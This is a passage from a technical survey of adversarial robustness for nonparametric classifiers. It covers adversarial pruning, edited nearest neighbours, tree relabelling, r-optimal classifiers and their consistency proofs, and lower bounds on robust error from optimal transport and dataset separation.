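Condensing after pruning is safer, because any subset of separated data is also separated, but it can still reduce robustness by moving the boundary. For instance, after pruning deletes the example at 0.15, the examples at 0.05 and 0.75 are enough to label the other five correctly, but they put the boundary at 0.40. This lowers robust accuracy at radius 0.1 from 100% to 87.5%.

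### Editing removes outvoted examples

*Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (Wilson, 1972) gives a deletion rule meant to make 1-NN more accurate. The rule deletes each training example whose label differs from the majority label among its K nearest neighbours, not counting the example itself. It makes all these decisions on the full training set, then runs 1-NN on what remains.

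With K = 3, the rule deletes the mislabelled example at 0.15. It may also delete the one at 0.35, depending on which of two equally distant points, 0.05 or 0.65, is counted as its third neighbour. In the worse case, robust accuracy is still about 94%.

Editing greatly improves accuracy. In one of Wilson's examples, with two normal distributions four standard deviations apart, the limiting error with K = 3 was about 10% higher than the lowest possible error. He estimated that reliably distinguishing the edited rule from the optimal one would take about 100,000 test decisions.

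Wilson's rule doesn't produce separated data, though. With four A examples at 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 and four B examples at 0.45, 0.46, 0.47 and 0.48, every example agrees with the majority of its three nearest neighbours, so the rule deletes nothing and the closest A and B remain 0.02 apart.

A fixed K also leaves some wrong labels in a large dataset. Suppose one label in ten is wrong. A wrong example survives if at least two of its three neighbours are also wrong, which happens with probability 2.8%. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, about 28 of the 1,000 wrong ones survive. The 1-NN error rate falls from 18% to about 10.3%, close to the minimum of 10%. But if the examples lie along a unit interval, the survivors are about 0.04 apart on average, and they get closer as the dataset grows. The confident-point method avoids this because its k grows with log n.

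### Choosing the separation for accuracy

Unlike Wilson's rule, the margin-based 1-NN rule that Kontorovich and Weiss studied separates the data. The rule, a slight variant of Gottlieb and colleagues' method, deletes the fewest examples needed (a minimum vertex cover) to leave differently labelled examples at least γ apart, where γ corresponds to 2r. It picks the γ that minimises the share of deleted examples plus a penalty that grows as γ shrinks.

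Kontorovich and Weiss prove that this classifier's error rate converges to the lowest possible, even when labels are noisy. The result concerns plain accuracy, and the best γ for accuracy may be much smaller than the attacker's budget requires. In the example where A has a weak majority between 0.3 and 0.7, the most accurate classifier predicts A there. Deleting a minimum vertex cover keeps the A examples in the middle only if γ is below about 0.067, and a γ of that size protects against changes of only up to about 0.033.

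The penalty is also far too conservative for choosing γ on ordinary datasets. Its first term is (4/γ)·(c/n)^(1/(2(ddim+1))), where c is a constant that depends on the doubling dimension. With ddim = 2, γ = 0.2 and c = 1, reducing this term to 0.1 takes 64 trillion examples. Kontorovich and Weiss therefore also tried choosing γ by cross-validation in simulations on a two-dimensional spiral with noisy labels. The cross-validated version had the lowest error at every sample size they tested, ahead of tuned k-NN and a support vector machine. The version with the penalty reached similar error on large samples and ran faster. They didn't test any attacks.

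*Active Nearest-Neighbor Learning in Metric Spaces* (2016) later replaced the deletion step with a vote. Its rule chooses representative points and gives each one the majority label of the training examples closest to it. The rule's error rate also converges to the minimum. If the representatives are at least γ apart, those with different labels are too, so no vertex cover is needed. The vote can also replace a representative's wrong label, whereas deletion would remove the point. However, test inputs can be as far as γ from the nearest representative, so many may lie close to a boundary.

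### Relabelling the leaves of a tree

Even when the training data are separated, a decision tree can place a threshold right next to an example. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, Vos and Verwer (2023) address this after training. They keep all the splits and relabel the leaves so that as many training examples as possible are classified correctly under every attack of size r.

A tree with L leaves has 2^L possible labellings for two classes, but a matching finds the best one. An attacker who can move an example by up to r can make it reach several leaves, and the example is classified correctly under attack only if all those leaves have its label. Two examples with different labels conflict if they can reach the same leaf. The method builds a graph of these conflicts, finds a minimum vertex cover with Hopcroft-Karp and König's theorem, and sets aside the examples in the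 cover. This removes every conflict, so the remaining examples that can reach a given leaf all share a label, which the leaf is then given.

This graph contains every conflict that adversarial pruning would find. If two examples are at most 2r apart, their midpoint is within r of both, so both can reach the leaf containing that midpoint. The graph usually has additional conflicts, because examples more than 2r apart can share a large leaf. The method may therefore give up on more examples than pruning deletes, but the rest are certain to be robust on the finished tree.

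Suppose a tree fits all eight examples in the table above, with thresholds at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. At r = 0.1, the mislabelled example shares leaves with all three A examples, so the minimum cover contains only that example. The leaf between 0.10 and 0.20 changes from B to A, which removes the island.

However, relabelling can't move a threshold. In the earlier example with five points, an ordinary tree splits vertically at 0.5, and two points lie 0.01 from the line. No labelling of its two leaves makes more than three of the five points robust at radius 0.1, while a tree with better splits makes all five robust. Only the original labelling and the one that labels both leaves A reach three, so relabelling could produce a constant classifier.

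Vos and Verwer tested the method on ten datasets with 195 to 6,497 examples, using attack radii between 0.005 and 0.1 in the maximum-coordinate norm. They limited single trees and boosted trees to depth 5, used 100 trees in each ensemble, and computed exact attacks. These are the averages over the ten datasets:

| Model | Robust accuracy, undefended | After adversarial pruning | After relabelling | Plain accuracy, undefended | Plain accuracy after relabelling |
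|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 62.8% | 62.6% | 74.8% | 84.5% | 81.7% |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 62.0% | 76.0% | 88.8% | 81.4% |
| Boosted trees | 55.7% | 56.8% | 75.0% | 86.3% | 80.5% |

Relabelling beat pruning in 28 of the 30 comparisons, tied in one and narrowly lost in one. On five of the ten datasets, pruning did not change any of the three models' scores, probably because no differently labelled examples were close enough to conflict. The ordinary trees were still fragile on those datasets because of where their thresholds fell.

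A classifier that always predicts the most common label would have a robust accuracy of about 64% on average, higher than any of the undefended or pruned models. Some of the gain from relabelling comes from making models predict the most common label more often. On a dataset about biodegradable chemicals, all three relabelled models had plain and robust accuracies of about 66%, the share of the larger class. Before relabelling, their plain accuracy was between 82% and 87%. On the wine data, the relabelled ensembles had a robust accuracy of only 48% to 49%, although 63% of the examples belong to one class.

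Relabelling works best when combined with robust splitting. GROOT chooses which examples to move across a threshold one split at a time, so some leaves end up with poor labels. Relabelling raised the average robust accuracy of GROOT forests from 73.7% to 79.9%, the best result in the study. Vos and Verwer report that relabelling never lowered the average score for single trees, but on one dataset the score of GROOT trees fell from 89.2% to 88.9%.

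They also tried using the size of the maximum matching to choose the splits. The resulting trees were about as robust as relabelled GROOT trees, but training on 2,000 examples took more than an hour, while relabelling a finished tree took seconds.

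## How pruning approaches the most robust classifier possible

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved for two classes that, with enough data, adversarial pruning followed by nearest neighbours or a suitable kernel classifier does about as well against an attacker as any classifier can. The result depends on how performance is measured, because the most accurate classifier may be very easy to attack.

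### Perfect accuracy is the wrong target

The Bayes-optimal classifier returns the likelier label at every input, so no classifier is more accurate. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example in which its robust accuracy is zero. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of the label plus oscillates:

η(x) = ½ + ½ · sin(4πx/r)

(The published formula lacks the second ½, so its values run from −0.5 to 1.5 and can't be probabilities.)

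With r = 0.1, the likelier label changes every 0.025. The Bayes-optimal classifier follows every change and is about 82% accurate. But an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can always reach an input with the other label, so robust accuracy at that radius is 0%. A classifier that always returns plus is right half of the time and no attack can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is 50%. (It is exactly one half when 2/r is a whole number, and slightly more otherwise.)

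No classifier does better than that here. Each switch from one label to the other creates a stretch of length 0.2 with no robust inputs, which lowers robust accuracy by 10 percentage points. Placing the switch well recovers at most 1.6 points.

### The r-optimal classifier

Yang and colleagues define the best possible classifier through the regions in which it is robust. For each label j, choose a region Sⱼ of inputs to defend with that label. The goal is to maximise

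Σⱼ ∫_{Sⱼ} p(j | x) dμ(x)

subject to any two points in different regions being more than 2r apart. Here μ is the distribution of inputs and p(j | x) is the probability of label j at x, so each integral is the probability that a new example lies in Sⱼ and has label j. The r-optimal classifier returns j at every input within r of the best Sⱼ, and may return anything elsewhere. At r = 0 it is the Bayes-optimal classifier. (The paper asks for a distance of at least 2r. At exactly 2r, the midpoint between two regions would need both labels.)

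To prove that this classifier has the highest possible robust accuracy, let Sⱼ be the region where any given classifier returns j and continues to do so under every change of size up to r. An example counts towards robust accuracy exactly when it lies in the region for its own label, so robust accuracy equals the sum above. These regions also satisfy the distance condition, because if two points in different regions were 2r apart or less, their midpoint would be within r of both and would need two labels. No classifier's robust accuracy can therefore exceed the maximum of that sum.

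The other half of the argument starts from the best regions Sⱼ. No input is within r of two of them, because the triangle inequality would then put a point of one within 2r of a point of the other, which their separation rules out. A classifier can therefore return j for every input within r of Sⱼ without conflict. This makes every point of Sⱼ robust with label j, so the classifier reaches the maximum.

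In the earlier example with a weak majority, 60% of the examples between 0.3 and 0.7 have label A and all others have label B. The r-optimal classifier for this data changes with the radius.

| Attack radius | Where the r-optimal classifier predicts A | Its robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 79.2% | 77.6% |
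| 0.03 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 76.8% | 74.4% |
| 0.05 | nowhere | 76% | 68% |

An attacker can change the prediction for inputs close to either side of a boundary. Moving the boundary into the middle region is worthwhile because it gives up A predictions that are right only 60% of the time to protect B predictions outside the region, which are always right. Above a radius of about 0.033, predicting A in the middle region loses more accuracy under attack than it gains, so the r-optimal classifier always predicts B.

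When the class densities are smooth, the same trade-off gives an equation for the boundary. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) studies the r-optimal classifier for two classes, which it calls the adversarial Bayes classifier. With a single feature, let p₊(x) and p₋(x) be the densities of plus and minus examples. If the classifier switches from minus to plus at a, then a must satisfy p₊(a + r) = p₋(a − r). Moving the boundary slightly to the right loses plus examples near a + r and gains minus examples near a − r, and at the best position the two amounts are equal. At r = 0 this is the usual condition that both labels are equally likely at the boundary.

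The Bayes-optimal label at an input depends only on the label probabilities there, but the r-optimal label also depends on how the classifier labels nearby inputs. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) stresses that the best robust classifier therefore can't be constructed point by point. Frank cites proofs that such a classifier always exists for two classes.

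There may be more than one most robust classifier. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1. A boundary at 1 gives a robust accuracy of 84% at radius 0 and 69% at radius 0.5. Above a radius of 1 it gives less than 50%, so the two constant classifiers, which assign every point to the same class, are better, with 50% each.

### The same problem on a sample

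Pruning solves this optimisation problem with the training set in place of the distribution. It chooses a set of examples for each label, requires differently labelled examples to be more than 2r apart, and maximises the number of examples kept instead of their probability. Yang and colleagues used this parallel to argue, but did not prove, that a classifier trained on the pruned set should approximate the r-optimal one.

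Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri supplied the proof a few months later. They call a method r-consistent if, for every data distribution and every small γ and ε, a large enough training set makes it very likely that

robust accuracy at radius r − γ ≥ (robust accuracy of the r-optimal classifier at radius r) − ε.

They show that pruning at radius r makes these two methods r-consistent:

- k-nearest neighbours, if k/n tends to zero
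- a kernel classifier, if its bandwidth h tends to zero and K(cu)/K(u) tends to zero for every c > 1 as u grows

The kernel condition is the one that separated data already required.

Neither condition sets a minimum amount of averaging. When labels are noisy, ordinary k-NN needs a k that grows with the training set to reach the best possible accuracy. After pruning, k = 1 is enough, because pruning has already taken a kind of majority vote. In a region much smaller than r, all kept examples have the same label, and this tends to be the more common label because pruning keeps as many examples as possible.

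The definition also doesn't require a unique best classifier, because it refers only to the best robust accuracy. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that uniqueness does matter for adversarial training with a convex loss, the usual kind. If the inputs have a density, minimising such a loss under attack is guaranteed to lead to the best robust accuracy only if the best classifier is unique in Frank's sense. Frank counts two best classifiers as the same if every way of labelling the area where they disagree also gives a best classifier. The two constant classifiers in the normal example don't meet this condition.

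### Why the radius has to be slightly smaller

The small reduction γ matters when classes are exactly 2r apart. Suppose plus inputs are spread evenly along a line and minus inputs along a parallel line 0.2 away, with both classes equally common. At a Euclidean radius of 0.1, no classifier can be robust at both a plus input and the minus input directly opposite it, so robust accuracy can't exceed 50%.

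In a random sample, no two examples are directly opposite each other, so every plus is more than 0.2 from every minus and pruning deletes nothing. The 1-NN boundary runs between the lines with small bumps, which shrink as the sample grows. At any radius below 0.1, robust accuracy approaches 100%. At exactly 0.1, even tiny bumps affect robust accuracy, which approaches about 38% instead of 50%.

The lowest possible error under attack can jump when the data change slightly. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes three classes whose balls all touch at one point. Moving one class away by an arbitrarily small distance lowers that error from 2/3 to 1/3.

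### The proof

The proof compares the trained classifier with the r-optimal one in four steps.

The highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach on the sample is m/n, where m is the number of examples that pruning keeps out of n. If a classifier is correct and robust at two training examples with different labels, the midpoint argument shows that they are more than 2r apart. The examples at which a classifier is correct and robust therefore form an r-separated set. No such set is larger than the one pruning keeps, so no classifier can be correct and robust at more than m examples.

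**The trained classifier nearly reaches that fraction.** 1-NN reaches it exactly, because every kept example keeps its label under every change of size up to r. For larger k, we can cover the space with small balls of radius γ. With enough data, nearly all kept examples are in balls that contain at least k of them, because pruning keeps at least half of the data and k/n tends to zero. When an attacker moves one of these examples by at most r − γ, at least k kept examples are within r + γ of the new point and all differently labelled ones are farther away, so the vote is unanimous. For kernel classifiers, distant examples still count, but their weight becomes negligible.

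**The kept fraction, m/n, is at least about as high as the r-optimal classifier's true robust accuracy.** If an r-optimal classifier is fixed before the sample is drawn, its robust accuracy on the sample is close to its true robust accuracy, by the law of large numbers. Its robust accuracy on the sample can't exceed m/n, so m/n can't be much below its true robust accuracy. With about 3,700 examples, m/n is at most 0.02 below it with 95% probability, whatever the number of features.

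Success on the sample carries over to new inputs. The trained classifier depends on the sample, so the law of large numbers alone doesn't prove this. As before, s balls of radius γ cover nearly all the data. If the classifier succeeds at a plus example, meaning it is correct and robust there at radius ρ, it also returns plus at every other input in the same ball, with a robustness radius of at least ρ − 2γ. For small γ, no ball can contain successes of both labels, so the balls with successes split into plus balls and minus balls. New examples with the matching label succeed there too. There are at most 2^s possible sets of plus balls. With enough data, the share of plus examples in each set is close to its true probability for all sets at once, and the same is true for minus.

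1-NN then has robust accuracy close to m/n on new inputs at radius r − 2γ, and m/n is at least about the r-optimal score. Since γ can be arbitrarily small, this proves r-consistency.

### Unstable boundaries with the same robust accuracy

Wang and colleagues rejected the largest separated subset because they considered it unstable. The proof also addresses this objection, since it uses only the number of kept examples and therefore applies to whichever solution the algorithm returns.

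In the earlier example where the boundary depended on chance, robust accuracy was 90% wherever the boundary fell, which is also the r-optimal score. The theorem guarantees neither plain accuracy nor the same prediction from two training runs, so the objection remains valid for anyone who needs either.

The same reasoning applies to approximate pruning. Any r-separated subset with m′ examples gives 1-NN a score of at least m′/n on the sample, and this carries over to new inputs as before. A greedy algorithm removes at most twice as many examples as the smallest possible deletion. If the smallest deletion removes 4% of the data, the greedy algorithm's guarantee is at most four percentage points below that of exact pruning. If the smallest deletion removes 30%, the guarantee could be 30 points lower.

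### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem is for two classes. For 1-NN, the argument above also holds for more than two, but exact pruning is then NP-hard and approximate pruning has the weaker guarantee.

The theorem doesn't cover decision trees or random forests because it requires weights that don't depend on the training labels, and ordinary trees use those labels to choose their splits. Histograms meet this requirement but fail the theorem's other condition because of their empty cells.

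The theorem also gives no useful sample size. The paper's lemma requires on the order of s · 2^(2s) examples, where s is the number of balls, to make the shares accurate for all sets of balls. For two features between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.01 in the maximum-coordinate norm, 2,500 balls cover the square, so 2^(2s) is about 10^1505.

Hoeffding's inequality reduces the requirement to order s. In this case, about 2.2 million training examples then give a margin of 0.02 for each label with 95% probability. That is still a lot for two features, and s grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 10^17 with ten.

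*Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) points out that this work doesn't establish the best possible rate. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, derive such rates for another method. They fit a polynomial to the labels in each cell of a grid and choose the cell size by testing under attack. They measure how far the error under attack exceeds the ordinary error of the Bayes-optimal classifier, and assume that η is smooth and rarely close to ½.

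In one case, inputs have a single feature, η changes at most in proportion to distance, and the share of inputs with η within t of ½ is at most of order √t. The excess error is then of order n^(−1/2) + r^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the terms are 0.01 and 0.18 for 10,000 examples and r = 0.1. More data reduces only the first term. In the worst case, the second remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

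Zhang and colleagues also show that, for a range of attack sizes, a method with the best possible rate for plain accuracy can't also have the best possible rate under attack. In the case above with r = n^(−1/2), the gap grows as n^(1/24), which is only a factor of 1.8 for a million examples.

Pruning is optimal in the limit, but other methods can do better on small datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods on 569 breast-tumour cases with three features, using 80% for training. All methods assumed an attack radius of 0.08. Averaged over attack sizes from 0 to 0.08, the test error was 6.4% for the polynomial method, 6.8% and 7.0% for two adversarially trained neural networks, 8.9% for pruned k-NN, and 9.6% for Wang and colleagues' confident-point method.

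### Half-moons with more and more data

On the half-moons without noise, where pruning has nothing to delete, the robust accuracy of 1-NN approached 1 and that of the histogram fell towards 0.5. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also tested a version with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08. They pruned at r = 0.1 and, following the theorem, attacked with a slightly smaller radius of 0.09. Their attacks find an adversarial example whenever one exists, so the scores are true robust accuracies on the test points. As the training set grew, pruned 1-NN levelled off at about 0.8 and the pruned histogram at about 0.7.

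The ranking agrees with the theory. But the paper doesn't give the r-optimal score for the noisy half-moons, so the experiment can't show whether 0.8 is the best possible.

### One radius for every input

Pruning and the r-optimal classifier both use the same radius everywhere. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri criticised this in their 2021 paper because classes may be close together in one part of the data and far apart in another. A large radius then reduces accuracy where the classes are close, while a small one requires too little robustness where they are far apart.

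Suppose inputs are spread evenly over three intervals, with label A from 0 to 0.2, label B from 0.24 to 0.44, and label A again from 0.8 to 1. There are no wrong labels. With enough data, ordinary 1-NN puts its boundaries at 0.22 and 0.62. It is 100% accurate, but its robust accuracy at radius 0.1 is 73%.

Pruning at r = 0.1 deletes about 27% of the data to widen the gap between the first two intervals, yet robust accuracy stays at 73%. The first boundary can then be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.30, so plain accuracy can drop to 90%. All these boundaries are equally good under the r-optimal criterion. Choosing r = 0.01 avoids the deletions, but then a classifier scores no better under the criterion for achieving the much larger radius possible around 0.9.

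Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri propose an alternative, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes-optimal classifier. Wherever data occur, it returns the more likely label. Elsewhere, it returns the label it gives to the nearest place where data occur. In the example, its boundaries are at 0.22 and 0.62.

Each input x has a safe region made up of the points closer to x than to any input where the other label is at least as likely. For example, an input at 0.1 is safe up to 0.17, a distance of 0.07, while one at 0.9 is safe down to 0.67, a distance of 0.23. The classifier gives every point in a region the same label as x, and loses no accuracy by doing so. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger safe regions at every input, although one could have larger regions at some inputs.

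k-NN approaches this target without pruning if k grows faster than log n and k/n tends to zero. Without pruning, a kernel classifier must also average over enough neighbours, so its bandwidth h has to shrink slowly. For a Gaussian kernel, h must shrink more slowly than 1/√(ln n), which falls only from 0.33 to 0.27 as the number of examples n grows from 10,000 to a million. After pruning, the r-consistency theorem allows h to shrink at any speed.

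Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernels on overlapping circles with 20% label noise, where no classifier can be more than 80% accurate. They scored robustness on shrunken versions of the safe regions. An exponential kernel approached 80% on all of them. A polynomial kernel had good standard accuracy, but its robustness fell as the regions grew. Each score is an average over only three trials of 20 test points, so small differences mean little. One can't compute these scores on real data, because the safe regions depend on the unknown distribution.

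The larger drawback is that this target never trades accuracy for robustness. In the oscillating example, data occur everywhere, so the neighbourhood-preserving classifier is the Bayes-optimal one. It is 82% accurate, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change every prediction. A constant classifier would still be right half the time under the same attack.

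## What the number of deleted points says about any classifier

The smallest number of points that pruning must delete limits the robust accuracy of any classifier on the same data, including neural networks. If pruning at radius r must delete at least 4% of a sample, no deterministic classifier (one that always gives the same input the same label) can exceed 96% robust accuracy on that sample at that radius.

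This follows from the first steps of the r-consistency proof. An attacker can move either of two conflicting examples to their midpoint, so every classifier fails on at least one of them. 1-NN trained on the pruned set classifies every kept example correctly under attack. The smallest fraction of examples that must be deleted to remove all conflicts therefore equals the lowest possible robust error (one minus robust accuracy) on the sample.

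In Yang and colleagues' experiments with images of T-shirts and shirts, pruning deleted 491 of 12,000 examples at a separation of 0.1 and 4,652 at 0.3. If these separations are the full distances required between examples with different labels, every classifier has a robust error on the 12,000 examples of at least 4.1% at radius 0.05 and 38.8% at radius 0.15. These bounds apply to an attacker who alters the 25 features to which each image was reduced, not the pixels.

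The UCSD ML blog post suggests thinking of the deleted examples as the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. This is right for the number of deleted examples but often wrong for the individual examples, because equally small sets of deleted examples can contain different examples. A classifier can also label a deleted example correctly, as long as it gives up robustness at that example or at a conflicting one.

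Any set of conflicting pairs that share no examples gives a lower limit on the robust error, even without exact pruning, because every classifier fails on at least one example in each pair. If the greedy algorithm deletes 1,000 of 10,000 examples, it has found 500 such pairs. The lowest possible robust error is then between 5% and 10%, for any number of classes.

### Distances without midpoints

Unlike normed spaces, some metric spaces lack midpoints. Suppose only two inputs are valid, and they have different labels and are 1.5 apart. An attacker with a budget of 1 can't change either input, so a classifier that labels both correctly is also robust at both. Pruning at r = 1 would still delete one of them. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define robust accuracy for general metric spaces, but the r-consistency proof for pruning needs midpoints too.

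The same problem can arise with binary features when distance is the number of features that differ. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 can flip only one feature, so two inputs that differ in three features can't become the same input. Pruning at r = 1.5 would still treat them as a conflict. Rounding r down to a whole number fixes this. A more general solution is to define a conflict as two differently labelled examples that the attacker can turn into the same input.

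### The same number from optimal transport

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use that general definition to find out how much of a network's error under attack is unavoidable. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here it pairs the probability in one class with the probability in the other. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can turn both inputs into the same one, and 1 otherwise. If the two classes are equally common and C is the lowest average cost, then

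lowest robust error = (1 − C)/2

On a sample with k examples per class, the optimal pairing includes as many conflicting pairs as possible, so it contains a maximum matching of the conflict graph. If that matching has M pairs, C is 1 − M/k and the lowest error is M/(2k), which is the fraction of points that pruning deletes. In the six-point example at r = 1, M is 2 and k is 3, so the lowest error is 1/3. Bhagoji and colleagues note that for finite spaces their theorem is essentially König's theorem.

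They computed this limit for two classes each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They used 2,000 training images per class and compared the limit with the error of adversarially trained networks on the same images. In Euclidean distance, the networks did worse than the limit, and the gap grew with the attack radius. Adversarial training no longer converged above a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The attack on the networks can miss adversarial examples, so the true gap may be larger.

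In the maximum-coordinate norm, the limit was almost always zero. On CIFAR-10 it rose above zero only past a radius of 0.2, while existing defenses had worked only up to 0.1. At a radius of 0.5 it reached 50% on the two MNIST datasets, because any two images with pixels between 0 and 1 can then be altered into the same image.

### Three classes and randomised classifiers

Choosing labels at random can sometimes improve a classifier's average robust accuracy when there are three classes, but not when there are two. For example, if three points have three different labels and each is 1.9r from the other two in Euclidean distance, every pair conflicts. Pruning therefore keeps one point, and a deterministic classifier can be correct and robust at only one of the three.

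The three points form a triangle whose centre is 1.9r/√3 ≈ 1.10r from each corner, so no input is within r of all three. A randomised classifier can return a point's label at any input within r of that point alone, and choose between two points' labels with probability ½ each at any input within r of both. The attacker knows these probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Each point therefore gets its correct label with probability at least ½ whatever the attacker does, and the expected robust accuracy is 50% instead of 33%. No classifier does better, because at the midpoint of any pair the two labels' probabilities sum to at most 1.

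This advantage disappears if the points are at most √3·r ≈ 1.73r apart, because the attacker can then turn all three into the same input. In the maximum-coordinate norm, it disappears at every distance up to 2r, because three cubes that overlap in pairs always share a point. Randomising can still help in that norm when the conflicts form a longer odd cycle. If five examples form a ring where only neighbours conflict, a deterministic classifier can protect only two (40%), while a randomised one can reach 50%.

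Dai, Ding and colleagues turn this into a general method in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*. Let qᵥ be the probability that the classifier labels example v correctly under the worst attack. Their linear program maximises the average qᵥ, subject to the qᵥ adding up to at most 1 in every group of differently labelled examples that the attacker can turn into the same input. The paper calls such a group a hyperedge because it can join more than two examples. If every qᵥ has to be 0 or 1, only the pairs matter, and the best solution gives qᵥ = 1 to the examples that pruning keeps.

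With only the pairs, the program is equivalent to the one that approximate pruning uses, where xᵥ = 1 − qᵥ is the fraction of an example to delete. Hochbaum's rounding method therefore also limits how much randomising can help. With C classes, the lowest deterministic error is at most 2 − 2/C times the lowest randomised error. For three classes that factor is 4/3, and the triangle reaches it, with a deterministic error of 2/3 and a randomised error of 1/2.

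Finding the larger groups takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 4, Dai and colleagues solved the program with pairs in about three minutes and with groups of up to three in nearly three hours. With groups of four, it didn't finish within a day. But the larger groups made little difference. In the three-class tests, adding groups of three changed the result only when the lowest error was above about 40%.

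Dai and colleagues also estimated how well a deterministic classifier can do, using another form of approximate pruning. This method draws examples at random and keeps each one that is drawn before all the examples it conflicts with. If every example is equally likely to be drawn, one with d conflicts survives with probability 1/(d + 1). They instead weight the draws by the linear program's solution, so examples with many conflicts tend to be drawn later or not at all. With all ten classes, the resulting error was close to the lower limit at radii below about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so randomising the classifier can gain little at those radii.

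### Separated samples from overlapping classes

These dataset figures apply only to the images in the sample, and the lowest possible error on new data can be much higher. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* also solves a case where the distribution is known, which shows this difference clearly.

Suppose two equally common classes have 100 independent, normally distributed features with standard deviation 1. Every feature has mean 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other. An attacker who can change each feature by up to r can move each class's means towards the other's by r. For r up to 0.2, the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10·(0.2 − r). That error is 2.3% without an attack, 15.9% at r = 0.1 and 50% at r = 0.2.

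Pruning a sample from this distribution at r = 0.1 would almost certainly delete nothing. Two examples conflict only if they differ by at most 0.2 in all 100 features, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10^96 for a given pair from different classes. Even with a million examples, 1-NN would reach 100% robust accuracy on the sample, while no classifier can exceed about 84% on new inputs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also derives limits for the class distributions from their geometry in high dimensions.

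A large deletion is more informative than a small one. If pruning deletes 30% of about 3,700 examples, the margin of 0.02 from the r-consistency proof implies, with 95% confidence, that every classifier's robust error on new data is at least 28%. No similar calculation gives a guarantee from a small deletion.

Larger samples tend to give higher limits because they contain more close pairs. Dai and colleagues computed the lowest error for the digits 1, 4 and 7 at several Euclidean radii, allowing randomised classifiers:

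| Attack radius | Full training set | 1,000 training images per digit | 1,000 test images per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 25.9% | 22.8% | 21.8% |

The full training set has roughly six times as many images per digit, and its limit is higher in every row. The limit for the distribution itself is probably higher still.

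### Image classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close differently labelled images come to each other. They used the maximum-coordinate norm on the original pixels, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine classes. Pruning deletes nothing as long as r is below half the smallest distance:

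| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between differently labelled training images | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two rows leave out a few bad examples. One SVHN image occurs twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another is clearly mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet has three images that occur twice with different labels, and two other very noisy images.

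At the usual attack radii, pruning would therefore delete nothing from MNIST or CIFAR-10, at most 3 of 73,257 images from SVHN, and at most 8 of 257,748 from Restricted ImageNet. The lowest possible robust error on each of these training sets is below 0.005%.

Neural networks fall far short of that on new images. In the same study, an ordinary network classified 93.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none under attack at radius 0.031. Under attack, an adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training images correctly, but only 44% of test images. Overlap between the classes can't explain these failures, because the test images are also far from differently labelled training images, by at least 0.220 on CIFAR-10 and 0.110 on SVHN.

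A network can represent a much more robust classifier. Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images as well, and these were right on at least 99.9% of test images under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Such networks would be useless as a defense, but they show that the architecture isn't the obstacle on these images. The boundary doesn't have to be jagged either. For two classes, the function

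f(x) = (distance to the nearest minus − distance to the nearest plus)/(2r)

is at least 1 at every plus example and at most −1 at every minus example if the data are separated. It changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, so its sign has the same robustness guarantee as Gottlieb and colleagues' Lipschitz classifier.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. This follows from the distances for the images they measured. Because the example with 100 normal features would pass the same test, extending the conclusion to all possible images requires a further assumption, which they acknowledge.

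At larger radii, networks can do poorly even on the training images. Dai and colleagues trained networks to tell planes, birds and ships apart in CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images of each. At a Euclidean radius where the lowest possible error is close to zero, the trained network's error under attack was about 60%, compared with 67% for always giving the same answer.

They also tried something close to adversarial pruning on a network. At a radius of 3 on CIFAR-10, they removed every training image that the optimal classifier couldn't label correctly with certainty under attack. Training on the rest raised the error on the full training set from 57% to 64%, so the conflicting examples were evidently not what kept the network's error high.

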